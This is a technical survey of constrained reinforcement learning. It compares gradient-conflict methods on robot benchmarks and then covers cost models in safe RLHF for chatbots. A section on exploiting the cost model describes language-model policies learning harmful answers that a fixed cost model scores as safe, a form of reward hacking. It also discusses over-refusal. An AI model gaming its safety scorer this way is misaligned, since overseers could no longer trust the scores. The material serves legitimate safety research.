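| Task | Return, PPO | Return, risk-averse | Cost, PPO | Cost, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.3 | 2.6 | 151 | 0 |
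| Circle | 60.2 | 39.2 | 207 | 0 |
| Goal | 21.9 | 13.6 | 45 | 0 |
| Push | 0.9 | 2.4 | 38 | 0 |

The robot's return fell by 89 per cent on the button task and by about a third on the circle and goal tasks, but rose on the push task. Each figure averages only the last ten episodes. A policy that fails in one episode out of ten would complete ten episodes without failing 35 per cent of the time, so the zeros are weak evidence about rare events.

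### Risk-averse reward advantages

Some methods with similar names have no cost critic. Moghimi and Ku, for example, apply a spectral risk measure to the return, so training improves the episodes with the least reward. In the CVaR version, returns above a threshold all count the same, so an action's value rises only if it improves returns below that threshold. The reward advantage is still Q minus V, but both terms are defined on this adjusted return. The state includes the reward collected so far, for the same reason that a tail critic for cost needs the cost so far.

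Risk in the return can differ from the risk of harm, as with Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank. A risk-averse reward advantage discourages a robot from getting stuck in a harmless corner, but it may not discourage the robot from driving fast through hazards unless the designer has already included the harm in the reward.

In trading, losing money is itself the harm, so a single signal is enough. Moghimi and Ku trained agents to trade an asset whose price tends to return to a long-run average, using the CVaR of the worst fifth of returns as the objective. Over 10,000 simulated runs, their method had about the same CVaR as an earlier algorithm that takes the CVaR again at each step, but a higher average return.

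## Policy updates when reward and safety conflict

The Lagrangian method adds the reward and cost gradients, regardless of their directions, using a weight that depends on past costs. Other methods keep the gradients separate until the update, when the angle between them often determines how they are used.

Let g_R be the direction in parameter space that raises return fastest, estimated from the reward advantage. Let g_S be the direction that lowers cost or risk fastest, estimated from the cost or risk advantage with its sign reversed. The two conflict when they are more than 90 degrees apart, so that g_R·g_S is negative. A small step along either direction then worsens the other objective.

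g_R and g_S conflict severely under the three-action robot's present policy. g_R is proportional to (+6, 0, −6) and g_S to (−3, +1, +2), where the entries stand for going fast, going slowly and standing still. The dot product of these vectors is −30 and the angle between them is 161 degrees. Adding them gives (+3, +1, −4), which raises both return and cost.

### Switching between the two gradients

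The simplest way to avoid a bad mixture of reward and cost gradients is to follow only one of them at each update. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) trains separate critics for reward and cost and uses the cost critic to estimate the current policy's total cost. If the estimate is at most d + η, where d is the cost limit and η is a small tolerance, the update follows the reward gradient. Otherwise it follows the cost gradient. When several costs exceed their limits, the algorithm picks any one of them to reduce.

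CRPO's cost-only update resembles CPO's recovery step, but CPO uses that step only when no single update can bring the policy back within its cost limit. CRPO has an advantage over methods that use a Lagrange multiplier because it resumes maximizing reward as soon as the policy is back within the limit, whereas the multiplier falls only gradually.

The disadvantage is that consecutive updates can undo each other. Suppose the robot's cost limit equals its current cost of 2, with no tolerance, and one update can again change each probability by at most a fifth. A reward step raises return from 6 to 6.8 and cost from 2 to 2.33. The next update must lower cost, and it brings return back to 6.0 and cost down to 1.96. After both updates, the probability of going slowly has risen from 0.33 to 0.36 and little else has changed. The constrained update reached a return of 6.24 at a cost of 2 in one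 step.

Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates of CRPO, both the shortfall in return and the excess over the cost limit are at most proportional to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many updates cut the bounds to a tenth. For a policy represented by a neural network, a further error remains that shrinks as the network gets wider. The best earlier bound on violations for a multiplier method in that setting was proportional to 1/T^¼, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many updates. CRPO's guarantees apply to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, not to the last policy.

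Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits and ten seeds. CRPO kept costs almost exactly at the limits. A multiplier method with a tuned step size eventually satisfied the limits too, but it enforced them too strictly or too loosely during training and earned less reward. The choice of η made little difference to CRPO.

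### Projecting each gradient off the other

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove CRPO's back-and-forth. When the gradients conflict, their algorithm, PCRPO, removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g_R⁺ = g_R − (g_R·g_S / |g_S|²) g_S

g_S⁺ = g_S − (g_R·g_S / |g_R|²) g_R

PCRPO updates the policy along the average of the two projected gradients, g_R⁺ and g_S⁺. A small step along g_R⁺ leaves cost unchanged because g_R⁺ is at right angles to g_S, and a small step along g_S⁺ likewise leaves return unchanged. For the robot, g_R⁺ is (−0.43, +2.14, −1.71) and g_S⁺ is (−0.50, +1.00, −0.50). Their average, (−0.46, +1.57, −1.11), shifts probability from the other two actions to going slowly, which raises return and lowers cost. If the original gradients don't conflict, PCRPO averages them without projecting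 them.

Projection shortens the gradients, though. When the angle between them is 161 degrees, each keeps only about a third of its length, and when they point in exactly opposite directions, both become zero. This can happen anywhere along the trade-off between return and cost, so projection alone doesn't bring a policy to its cost limit.

PCRPO sets a band that includes the cost limit. It uses only the cost gradient when the policy's cost is above the band, only the reward gradient when the cost is below it, and both when the cost is inside it. The user sets the edges of the band, and the band can narrow during training. In the published experiments, the band ran from 35 to 45 for a walking robot with a limit of 40, and from 16 to 25 for the hopper with a limit of 25.

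Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO achieved higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on a walking task and a humanoid stand-up task. On the hopper, it also beat PPO-Lagrangian and the projection methods PCPO and CUP. On the ant, with a limit of 0.5, it stayed safe with a comparable reward. However, the band's width differed for nearly every task, and in the comparison with CRPO the algorithms did not account for safety during the first 640,000 steps. The proof shows that the sum of the two objectives improves, but not that each objective does.

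Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, object to PCRPO's fixed equal weights and its hand-set band. Their algorithm gives cost a weight that rises smoothly with the policy's average cost:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(average cost − m·d)))

The reward gradient has weight 1 − w. For example, with a cost limit d = 25, m = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the weight on cost, w, is 0.08 at an average cost of 15, 0.5 at 20 and 0.92 at 25. In a conflict, KFCPO projects only the safety gradient and leaves the reward gradient unchanged. A mixture of g_R and g_S⁺ can still raise cost, and with the robot's gradients it does unless w is above 0.95. Lim and Yoo accept this because the policy is still within its limit when the weight on reward is large. On Safety Gymnasium tasks, KFCPO's return was 10 to 50 per cent higher than that of the best competing method that stayed within the cost limit.

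A band or a smooth weight reduces the risk of overshooting, but it doesn't ensure that the policy uses all the cost it is allowed. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained return breaks the limit d in a finite problem, the best permitted policy has a cost of exactly d. If it cost less, mixing in a small share of an unconstrained best policy would raise the return and still respect the limit. The robot that goes fast a quarter of the time reaches its limit of 2 through this kind of mixing.

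Their update keeps g_R⁺ and adds a separate term proportional to the distance from the limit. This term lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and, by design, raises it when the policy is under. On a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, the method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods it was compared with. But the basic form of the term raises cost even when doing so brings no extra reward, which is hard to justify when each unit of cost is a collision.

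Reward and safety can also conflict while a robot explores, before any update. COX-Q, the off-policy algorithm by Li and colleagues, therefore applies the same idea to actions instead of network parameters. It looks for a change to the robot's next action on which the reward and cost critics don't conflict.

### Why recovery steps can block the best safe policy

For some harms, such as a robot hitting a person, the only sensible limit on expected cost is zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that no episode has any cost.

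Older methods behave differently when the cost limit is zero. The excess over the limit can never be negative, so an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, even if it is too high. CPO treats any policy with even a small chance of incurring a cost as over the limit, so it spends much of training on recovery steps.

*SB-TRPO* gives an example with two states in which these steps lead to the wrong policy. A robot at the door of a room could face the same choices. It can enter, which earns a reward, or stay outside. Inside, it can move carelessly, which has a cost, or carefully, which has none. The best policy is always to enter and move carefully.

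Suppose the untrained robot enters half the time and is careless half the time once inside. Its expected cost is proportional to the product of these two probabilities. A recovery step reduces this product as much as the trust region allows, so it never raises the probability of entering, which would increase the cost and use up part of the trust region. The robot becomes more careful but never enters more than half the time. With a reward of 1 for entering and γ = 0.99, its return can't exceed 0.495, although a policy with no cost could reach 0.99.

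SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires each policy update to achieve only a share β of the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows. It looks for the update with the highest return among those that meet this requirement. With β = 1, the rule reduces to CPO's update, including its recovery step.

For small steps and little discounting, the robot in the room example can achieve about 82 per cent of the largest possible reduction just by becoming more careful inside. With β = 0.75, the standard setting, it can therefore meet the requirement and still raise its probability of entering. As the robot becomes more careful, that share approaches 100 per cent, so the requirement restricts it less.

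The paper proves that, with β below 1 and exact updates in a finite problem, cost converges to its lowest achievable level and return converges to the highest level achievable at that cost. Each update removes a fixed share of the removable cost, so cost can't settle above its minimum. Because an update doesn't have to remove all the removable cost, the policy can always move a little towards the best safe policy.

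The algorithm calculates one trust-region step for reward and one for cost, then blends them, giving the cost step just enough weight for the blend to achieve a fraction β of the cost step's reduction in cost. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 0.2 and the cost step would lower it by 0.4. With β = 0.75, the blend must lower cost by 0.3, so the cost step gets a weight of about 0.83. If the reward step already lowers cost enough, the cost step gets zero weight.

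This blend doesn't resolve conflicts the way projection does. The proof that return also rises covers only cases where the cost step doesn't oppose the reward gradient. For the three-action robot, a blended step with a trust region of 0.01 lowers cost from 2 to about 1.8 and return from 6 to about 5.5. Under a cost limit of zero, this robot must eventually stand still anyway, because both of its other actions incur cost.

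### SB-TRPO against ten other methods

The experiments covered seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. The navigation tasks were at level 2, the most difficult. All ten competing methods had a cost limit of zero. The comparison excluded CRPO and PCRPO because their code wasn't publicly available.

Safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a cost counts as zero. If ten episodes each have a return of 10 and three include a collision, the safe reward is 7. Each cell in the table shows safe reward, then safety probability.

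| Method | Car circle | Point push | Point goal | Swimmer velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 0.33 / 79% | 1.6 / 68% | 48 / 98% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 / 86% | −0.29 / 59% | 1.3 / 47% | 18 / 57% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 / 81% | −0.49 / 78% | 0.09 / 79% | 1.3 / 33% |
| RCPO | 10 / 90% | −0.48 / 84% | −0.01 / 85% | 7.0 / 67% |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 / 96% | −0.20 / 66% | 2.2 / 34% | 15 / 88% |
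| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | −1.2 / 77% | −1.3 / 86% | −3.8 / 99% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 / 97% | −1.4 / 83% | −2.2 / 88% | −18 / 97% |

CPO and C-TRPO were often safe because they hardly attempted the task. In recorded episodes, their cars moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, and their swimmers stayed in place or went backwards. The update directions on the car's circle task suggest that recovery steps caused this. CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were mostly at least 90 degrees from the reward gradient, whereas SB-TRPO's were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from it.

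SB-TRPO combined safety with task progress more consistently than any other method, but it wasn't the best on every task. On the swimmer, P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty, had a safe reward of 94, about twice SB-TRPO's, with a safety probability of 88 per cent. On the hopper, CPO earned slightly more reward than SB-TRPO at zero cost, so CPO doesn't always get stuck when the cost limit is zero.

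SB-TRPO did not reach zero cost on the harder tasks either. On the point robot's goal task, nearly a third of episodes had a violation and the average cost was 18. *SB-TRPO* attributes the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect every method, and recommends additional safeguards when a robot is in use.

Raising SB-TRPO's β from 0.6 to 0.9 made its policies safer but lowered their reward, and the results fell along a nearly straight line. The other methods mostly fell below this line. Because each extra percentage point of safety reduced reward by about the same amount, the results don't identify a best β. The value of 0.75 came from a search on these benchmarks, while the competing methods ran with their library's default settings, which gives SB-TRPO some advantage.

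### Allowing some cost, and doing without a critic

In another set of runs, four of the competing methods had a cost limit of 15. The table shows three of them, again listing safe reward first and then safety probability.

| Method | Car circle, limit 0 | Car circle, limit 15 | Point goal, limit 0 | Point goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | 8.3 / 54% | −1.3 / 86% | 0.29 / 69% |
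| RCPO | 10 / 90% | 9.4 / 61% | −0.01 / 85% | 1.0 / 71% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 / 97% | 11 / 69% | −2.2 / 88% | 1.2 / 66% |

*SB-TRPO* presents these runs as evidence against positive limits, and the results on the easier tasks support that view. On the car's circle task, all three methods became much less safe. The swimmer used its allowance in almost every episode, and its safety probability fell to 1 per cent or less with all four methods.

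On the goal task, by contrast, RCPO and C-TRPO came close to SB-TRPO's result of 1.6 and 68 per cent when given a limit of 15. Much of SB-TRPO's lead on that task therefore disappears when the other methods have a limit they can nearly meet. Users of those methods would still have to find that limit for each task, which SB-TRPO avoids.

The main SB-TRPO experiments also use no critic. The algorithm weights each action by the total reward or cost observed after it, instead of by an advantage from GAE. A further comparison added learned critics for both reward and cost.

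| Version | Car goal | Point goal | Car circle | Swimmer velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed totals, β = 0.75 | 1.4 / 66% | 1.6 / 68% | 7.5 / 99% | 48 / 98% |
| Critics, β = 0.75 | 5.9 / 40% | 5.0 / 51% | 10.2 / 96% | 0.7 / 100% |
| Critics, β = 0.8 | 2.3 / 62% | 1.7 / 69% | 8.0 / 99% | 18 / 98% |

At the same β, adding critics made the policies less cautious on the three navigation tasks. Raising β to 0.8 brought the results close to those without critics, except on the swimmer, where results varied widely between seeds. Fitting the critics made each update take about 30 times as long. For this algorithm, with 20,000 steps of data per update, a cost critic changed the balance between reward and safety but gave no clear overall gain.

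When a batch contains no violations, the observed costs are all zero and the update follows reward alone. On the car's circle task, policies that had almost eliminated cost sometimes became unsafe again temporarily. *SB-TRPO* attributes this to the lack of any measure of how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. Fixing this weakness might require a better critic.

### A critic for accumulated unsafety

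Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, combine gradient projection with a new risk critic. They argue that a summed cost doesn't directly show whether a robot is heading for a violation, and that it gives little feedback once violations are rare.

Their critic starts from an unsafety score u(s) for each state. The score is 0 when the state satisfies every constraint and rises towards 1 as the violation grows. If H is the combined size of the violations, then

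u = 1 − exp(−ωH)

where ω sets the sensitivity. With ω = 1, an H of 0.7 gives a score of about 0.5. The Constraint Aggregation Function, F, carries these scores backwards along the policy's path:

F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) · E[ F(s′) ]

u can be read as the probability that the run ends in failure at the current step. The factor 1 − u is then the probability of surviving to the next step, so F stays between 0 and 1. If u can only be 0 or 1, F is the constraint decay function, which discounts a failure by the time until it happens. If ω is very small, F is proportional to an ordinary discounted sum of violations. F therefore lies between a failure-probability critic and a cost critic.

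Suppose a path has three states with unsafety 0, 0.5 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The last state has F = 1. The middle state has F = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, and the first has F = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

| State | Unsafety | F | Discounted sum of unsafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.855 | 1.26 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F rises steadily as the robot approaches the full violation. The summed cost is lowest in the worst state because less cost remains from there. Both critics give the safe first state a positive value because a violation lies ahead. For a policy that never violates a constraint, F is exactly zero. In practice, Hao and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the violation that is slightly positive even in safe states, so the boundary of the safe region is at a small positive value of F.

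The risk advantage of an action is the F it leads to, compared with the policy's average:

A(s, a) = γ(1 − u(s)) · ( F(s′) − E[ F(s′) ] )

s′ is the state that follows the action, and the average runs over the actions the policy might take. The paper uses the opposite sign. If two equally likely actions lead to states with F values of 0.9 and 0.3, the actions' advantages are +0.27 and −0.27 when the current state is safe. They shrink to +0.027 and −0.027 when the current state has an unsafety of 0.9, and they are zero at an unsafety of 1. The critic can therefore help a robot learn to avoid unsafe states, but it gives little guidance on how to recover once a serious violation is under way. Hao and colleagues acknowledge this and see a benefit in it, since risk then doesn't dominate the update when the robot can do little to correct its situation.

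### Choosing a direction that improves both

Cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO) uses this critic. When the return and risk gradients conflict, CCPO, like PCRPO, removes from each the component that points against the other. The "cone" is the set of all positively weighted sums of the two projected gradients. A small enough step along any of these sums raises return and lowers risk.

Take a task gradient of (2, 0) and a risk-descent gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which is at right angles to the risk-descent gradient, so it raises return but leaves risk unchanged to first order. The projected gradients are (1, 1) for the task and (0, 1) for risk. CCPO weights each by the length of the other original gradient, divided by the sum of both lengths:

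0.41 × (1, 1) + 0.59 × (0, 1) = (0.41, 1)

This direction has a dot product of 0.83 with the task gradient and 0.59 with the risk-descent gradient. Both are positive, so both objectives improve.

PCRPO's equal weights would give almost the same direction here, (0.5, 1). The two methods differ more when the gradients have very different sizes. If the task gradient were (200, 0), perhaps because the reward is in different units, PCRPO's update would be (50, 50.5), which would reduce risk very little relative to its length. CCPO's update would still point along (0.41, 1).

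With these weights, Hao and colleagues also prove the stronger guarantee that one fixed step size is small enough for every conflicting update to raise return and lower risk, regardless of how severe the conflict is or how much the gradients differ in length. The proof assumes exact gradients, smooth objectives and deterministic dynamics, in which the state and action fully determine the next state. In practice, the algorithm estimates both gradients from samples and an imperfect critic, so an update can still make either objective worse.

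CCPO has no cost limit. When the task and risk gradients are almost exactly opposed, it follows the risk gradient alone, and when they don't conflict, it adds the risk gradient to the task gradient with a fixed weight. It keeps reducing risk even when risk is already low, which suits hard constraints better than a cost limit of 25.

### Braking and navigation results

The first test was a car approaching a fixed obstacle, where the best way to brake can be calculated exactly. The dynamics are deterministic, and the state consists of two numbers, distance and speed. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states, with braking on average 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time but braked far less efficiently, at 39 per cent above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP each failed from at least one starting state. CCPO's critic also correctly identified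 the boundary of the states from which the car can still stop, except in regions CCPO had rarely visited.

The second test used four Safety Gymnasium goal tasks with five seeds each. The competing methods included FRI, an off-policy method based on the constraint decay function. Each cell shows the percentage of episodes with a constraint violation, then the return, averaged over the last tenth of training.

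| Method | Point goal | Car goal | Doggo goal | Racecar goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8% / 18.1 | 6.6% / 30.7 | 8.3% / 10.1 | 83.6% / 25.9 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

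On the first three tasks, CCPO had very few violations and a return at or near the top. On the racecar task, it gave up return for safety, with a return 9 per cent lower than PCRPO's and 22 per cent lower than CPO's. The comparison with PCRPO is the most informative, because both methods project gradients. But the methods differ in both their critics and their weights, and Hao and colleagues don't test the two changes separately.

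The cost limits of the competing methods are also unreported. If these methods had the usual limit of 25, they could incur some cost in every episode, while CCPO's target was always zero. This stricter target may partly explain why CCPO had fewer violations.

The results for CCPO and SB-TRPO on the point robot's goal task aren't comparable. CCPO had a return of 23.7 and violations in 5 per cent of episodes, compared with 2.4 and 32 per cent for SB-TRPO. But CPO, which both papers tested, also had a much higher return in Hao and colleagues' experiments, at 22.4 compared with −1.5 in *SB-TRPO*. *SB-TRPO* used the hardest version of the task and a cost limit of zero. CPO's return in Hao and colleagues' experiments is close to what other researchers found on the easier first level with a limit of 25, so CCPO probably faced fewer hazards than SB-TRPO.

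## Cost critics in the training of language models

A chatbot can do harm too, for example by explaining how to break into a neighbour's house. The methods built for robots also apply to chatbots if we treat writing as a series of decisions. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer.

A simulator can register every collision, but nobody can write a rule that detects every harmful answer. Developers therefore train a network, called a cost model, on human judgements of harm and use its score as the cost. The cost model scores the finished answer, whereas the cost critic predicts that score while the answer is still incomplete.

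*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, which extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's score.

### Separate labels and a meaningful zero

In ordinary RLHF, annotators give a single preference, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. If the prompt asks for help with a burglary, a detailed plan is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. Dai and colleagues asked about the two separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking for 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69 per cent for helpfulness and 67 per cent for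 safety, compared with 62 per cent for a single overall preference.

The reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings. If people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂, its loss is

−log σ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding 100 to every score leaves this loss unchanged. That does no damage to a reward, but a cost limit needs scores with a fixed meaning. The cost model's loss therefore includes the safety labels:

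−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(y₂) )

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The label terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If an unsafe answer scores 2 and a safe one scores −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. Raising both scores by 5 leaves the first term at 0.05 but increases the last to 4.02.

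In the first round of training, the cost model correctly classified 96 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 74 per cent of pairs.

### From a final score to every token

The cost is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the cost model's score. As with a robot's late collision, GAE passes very little of this score directly to the early tokens. The cost critic therefore has to predict a high cost as soon as an answer starts to comply with a harmful request.

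Safe RLHF also penalises the policy for drifting from the original model. It subtracts half of this penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost:

r = R − (β/2)D and c = C + (β/2)D

D is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's new probability to its original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. R and C are zero before the last token. The policy update uses the mixed advantage divided by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian often does. The two halves of the penalty then add up to (β/2)D for any λ, so raising λ shifts weight from helpfulness to harmlessness without changing the penalty for moving away from the original model.

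The published formula clips the cost objective in the same way as the reward objective, by taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, which is optimistic for cost. If the probability of a token with a positive cost advantage has risen by more than 10%, the clipped term no longer pushes it back down.

The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ( average cost − d )

which keeps λ above zero. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 units above the limit, one update raises λ by 8 per cent if λ is 1, but by only 0.8 per cent if λ is 0.1. The rule can therefore react slowly after a long safe period. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A negative limit is possible here because safe answers have negative costs.

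Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and collected new labels in each of the three rounds. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 all balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well than the multiplier did. Because a refusal counts as harmless, the harm rate doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

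The labels and models from this work remain in use. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its cost signal from a Safe RLHF cost model trained on that dataset.

### Exploiting the cost model

If a robot's cost critic underestimates the danger of an action, later collisions can correct it. A language model's cost critic learns from the scores of a cost model that doesn't change while the policy trains, so it can predict those scores perfectly and still be wrong about harm. The policy may then learn to produce harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) describes this problem for reward models, where policies exploit accidental correlations to raise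 the score while their answers get worse. A cost model is the same kind of network, so it probably has the same weakness.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. The model classified one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the answer described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". It can also classify harmful instructions as safe when they avoid such words.

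One study collected a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model classified 94 of the answers as safe. The study's new cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those. On the same Safe RLHF model's answers to XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words, the old cost model scored 0.07 and the new one 0.91.

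These figures may overstate the fault. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that a Safe RLHF cost model rated 91 per cent of a Safe RLHF chatbot's answers as safe. The prompts were different, but the gap is so large that the two groups may also have applied the cost model differently.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the loss function for the misclassified answers. With k answers to a prompt there are k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero. This assumes that each label counts once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, both answers' labels count in every comparison. If a safe answer scores zero, its label pushes the score down at least as strongly as a comparison with any lower-scoring answer pushes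 it up. The misclassified answers therefore more likely come from the training data or the network than from this imbalance.

CS-RLHF, by Pandit and colleagues, trains its cost model on safety labels alone and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Across 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred its answers to Safe RLHF's 59 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half. Because CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the update, this comparison doesn't show which change helped. Dai and colleagues had found that a plain safety classifier worked much worse as a cost signal than their combination of rankings and labels.

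### Limits on individual answers and on the tail

Negative costs let a chatbot offset a harmful answer with a very harmless one, which Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a cost limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. Robot tasks don't have this problem, because under the same limit a robot cannot make up for a collision by driving safely afterwards.

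The RePO algorithm replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so the average is zero only if every answer is safe. The update uses only the reward advantage for safe answers and the mixed advantage for unsafe ones. RePO classifies answers as safe or unsafe by their total cost, because an answer with a negative cost advantage can still be unsafe. It keeps both critics, and its penalty weight can only rise, up to a cap.

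The table shows the share of answers rated safe by the cost model and by GPT-4. The last column gives the change in the reward model's average score.

| Starting model | Training | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 42% | 22% | – |
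| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on every measure. On Alpaca-7B, the gap between the two judges was 20 points before training, 39 after Safe RLHF and 24 after RePO. We would expect the gap to widen if the policy exploited the cost model, but it could also have widened because GPT-4 judged partly different prompts, on which training helped less.

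Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on average cost but add a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model with a safety margin and then measures its cost on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit; otherwise it returns no model. For example, if the limit is 0 and the costs of 1,000 answers have a standard deviation of 10, the 95 per cent confidence bound is about 0.52 above the measured average. A model with an average of −1 therefore passes, and one with an average of −0.3 fails.

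This guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model with the ranking loss alone, which does not set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a score of zero.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAD, which uses the whole distribution of costs. RAD compares each quantile of the new policy's costs with the same quantile for the original model, adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. Putting extra weight on the highest quantiles makes this a limit on the tail, much like CVaR. However, the total leaves out quantiles that get worse. If costs fell by 30 in the better half of answers and rose by 10 in the worse half, the equally weighted total would be 15, enough to meet the requirement of 10 used in the experiments.

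For a three-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 55 per cent of answers as safe before this training, 93 per cent after Safe RLHF and 97 per cent after the CVaR version of RAD. The reward model scored the CVaR version as less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 25 per cent. These figures varied by 7 to 8 points between training runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

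### Comparing answers instead of training critics

Safe RLHF needs six networks during training: the policy, the original model, the reward and cost models, and a critic for each of those two. HC-RLHF and RAD drop both critics, as does group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its score minus this average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't identify which words caused the harm. This loses less information than it would in a robot task, because the cost arrives only at the end of the answer.

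*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe, 2026) shows that if the algorithm mixes reward and costs before normalising them, changing one Lagrange multiplier also alters the relative weight of the reward and the other costs. The paper's method normalises each signal separately before mixing them. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, it met its constraints more closely than the usual approach, with equal or better task performance. The robot training in *SafeDojo* builds on this method.

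Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, gives a case where the multiplier λ has no effect. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help, and the penalty changes it to 1 − (1 + λ)p. Suppose four answers have p values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their normalised advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60 whether λ is 0 or 4, because the factor 1 + λ cancels when the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In Han's experiments with this normalisation, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

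A second problem comes from errors in the scoring model. Han trained a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, under two limits. It could give harmful help in at most 10 per cent of its answers to harmful requests and refuse at most 10 per cent of harmless requests. The scorer ranked answers well but overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the model could have met the refusal limit only with a true rate of −6 per cent. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, although the model refused about 2 per cent of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm.

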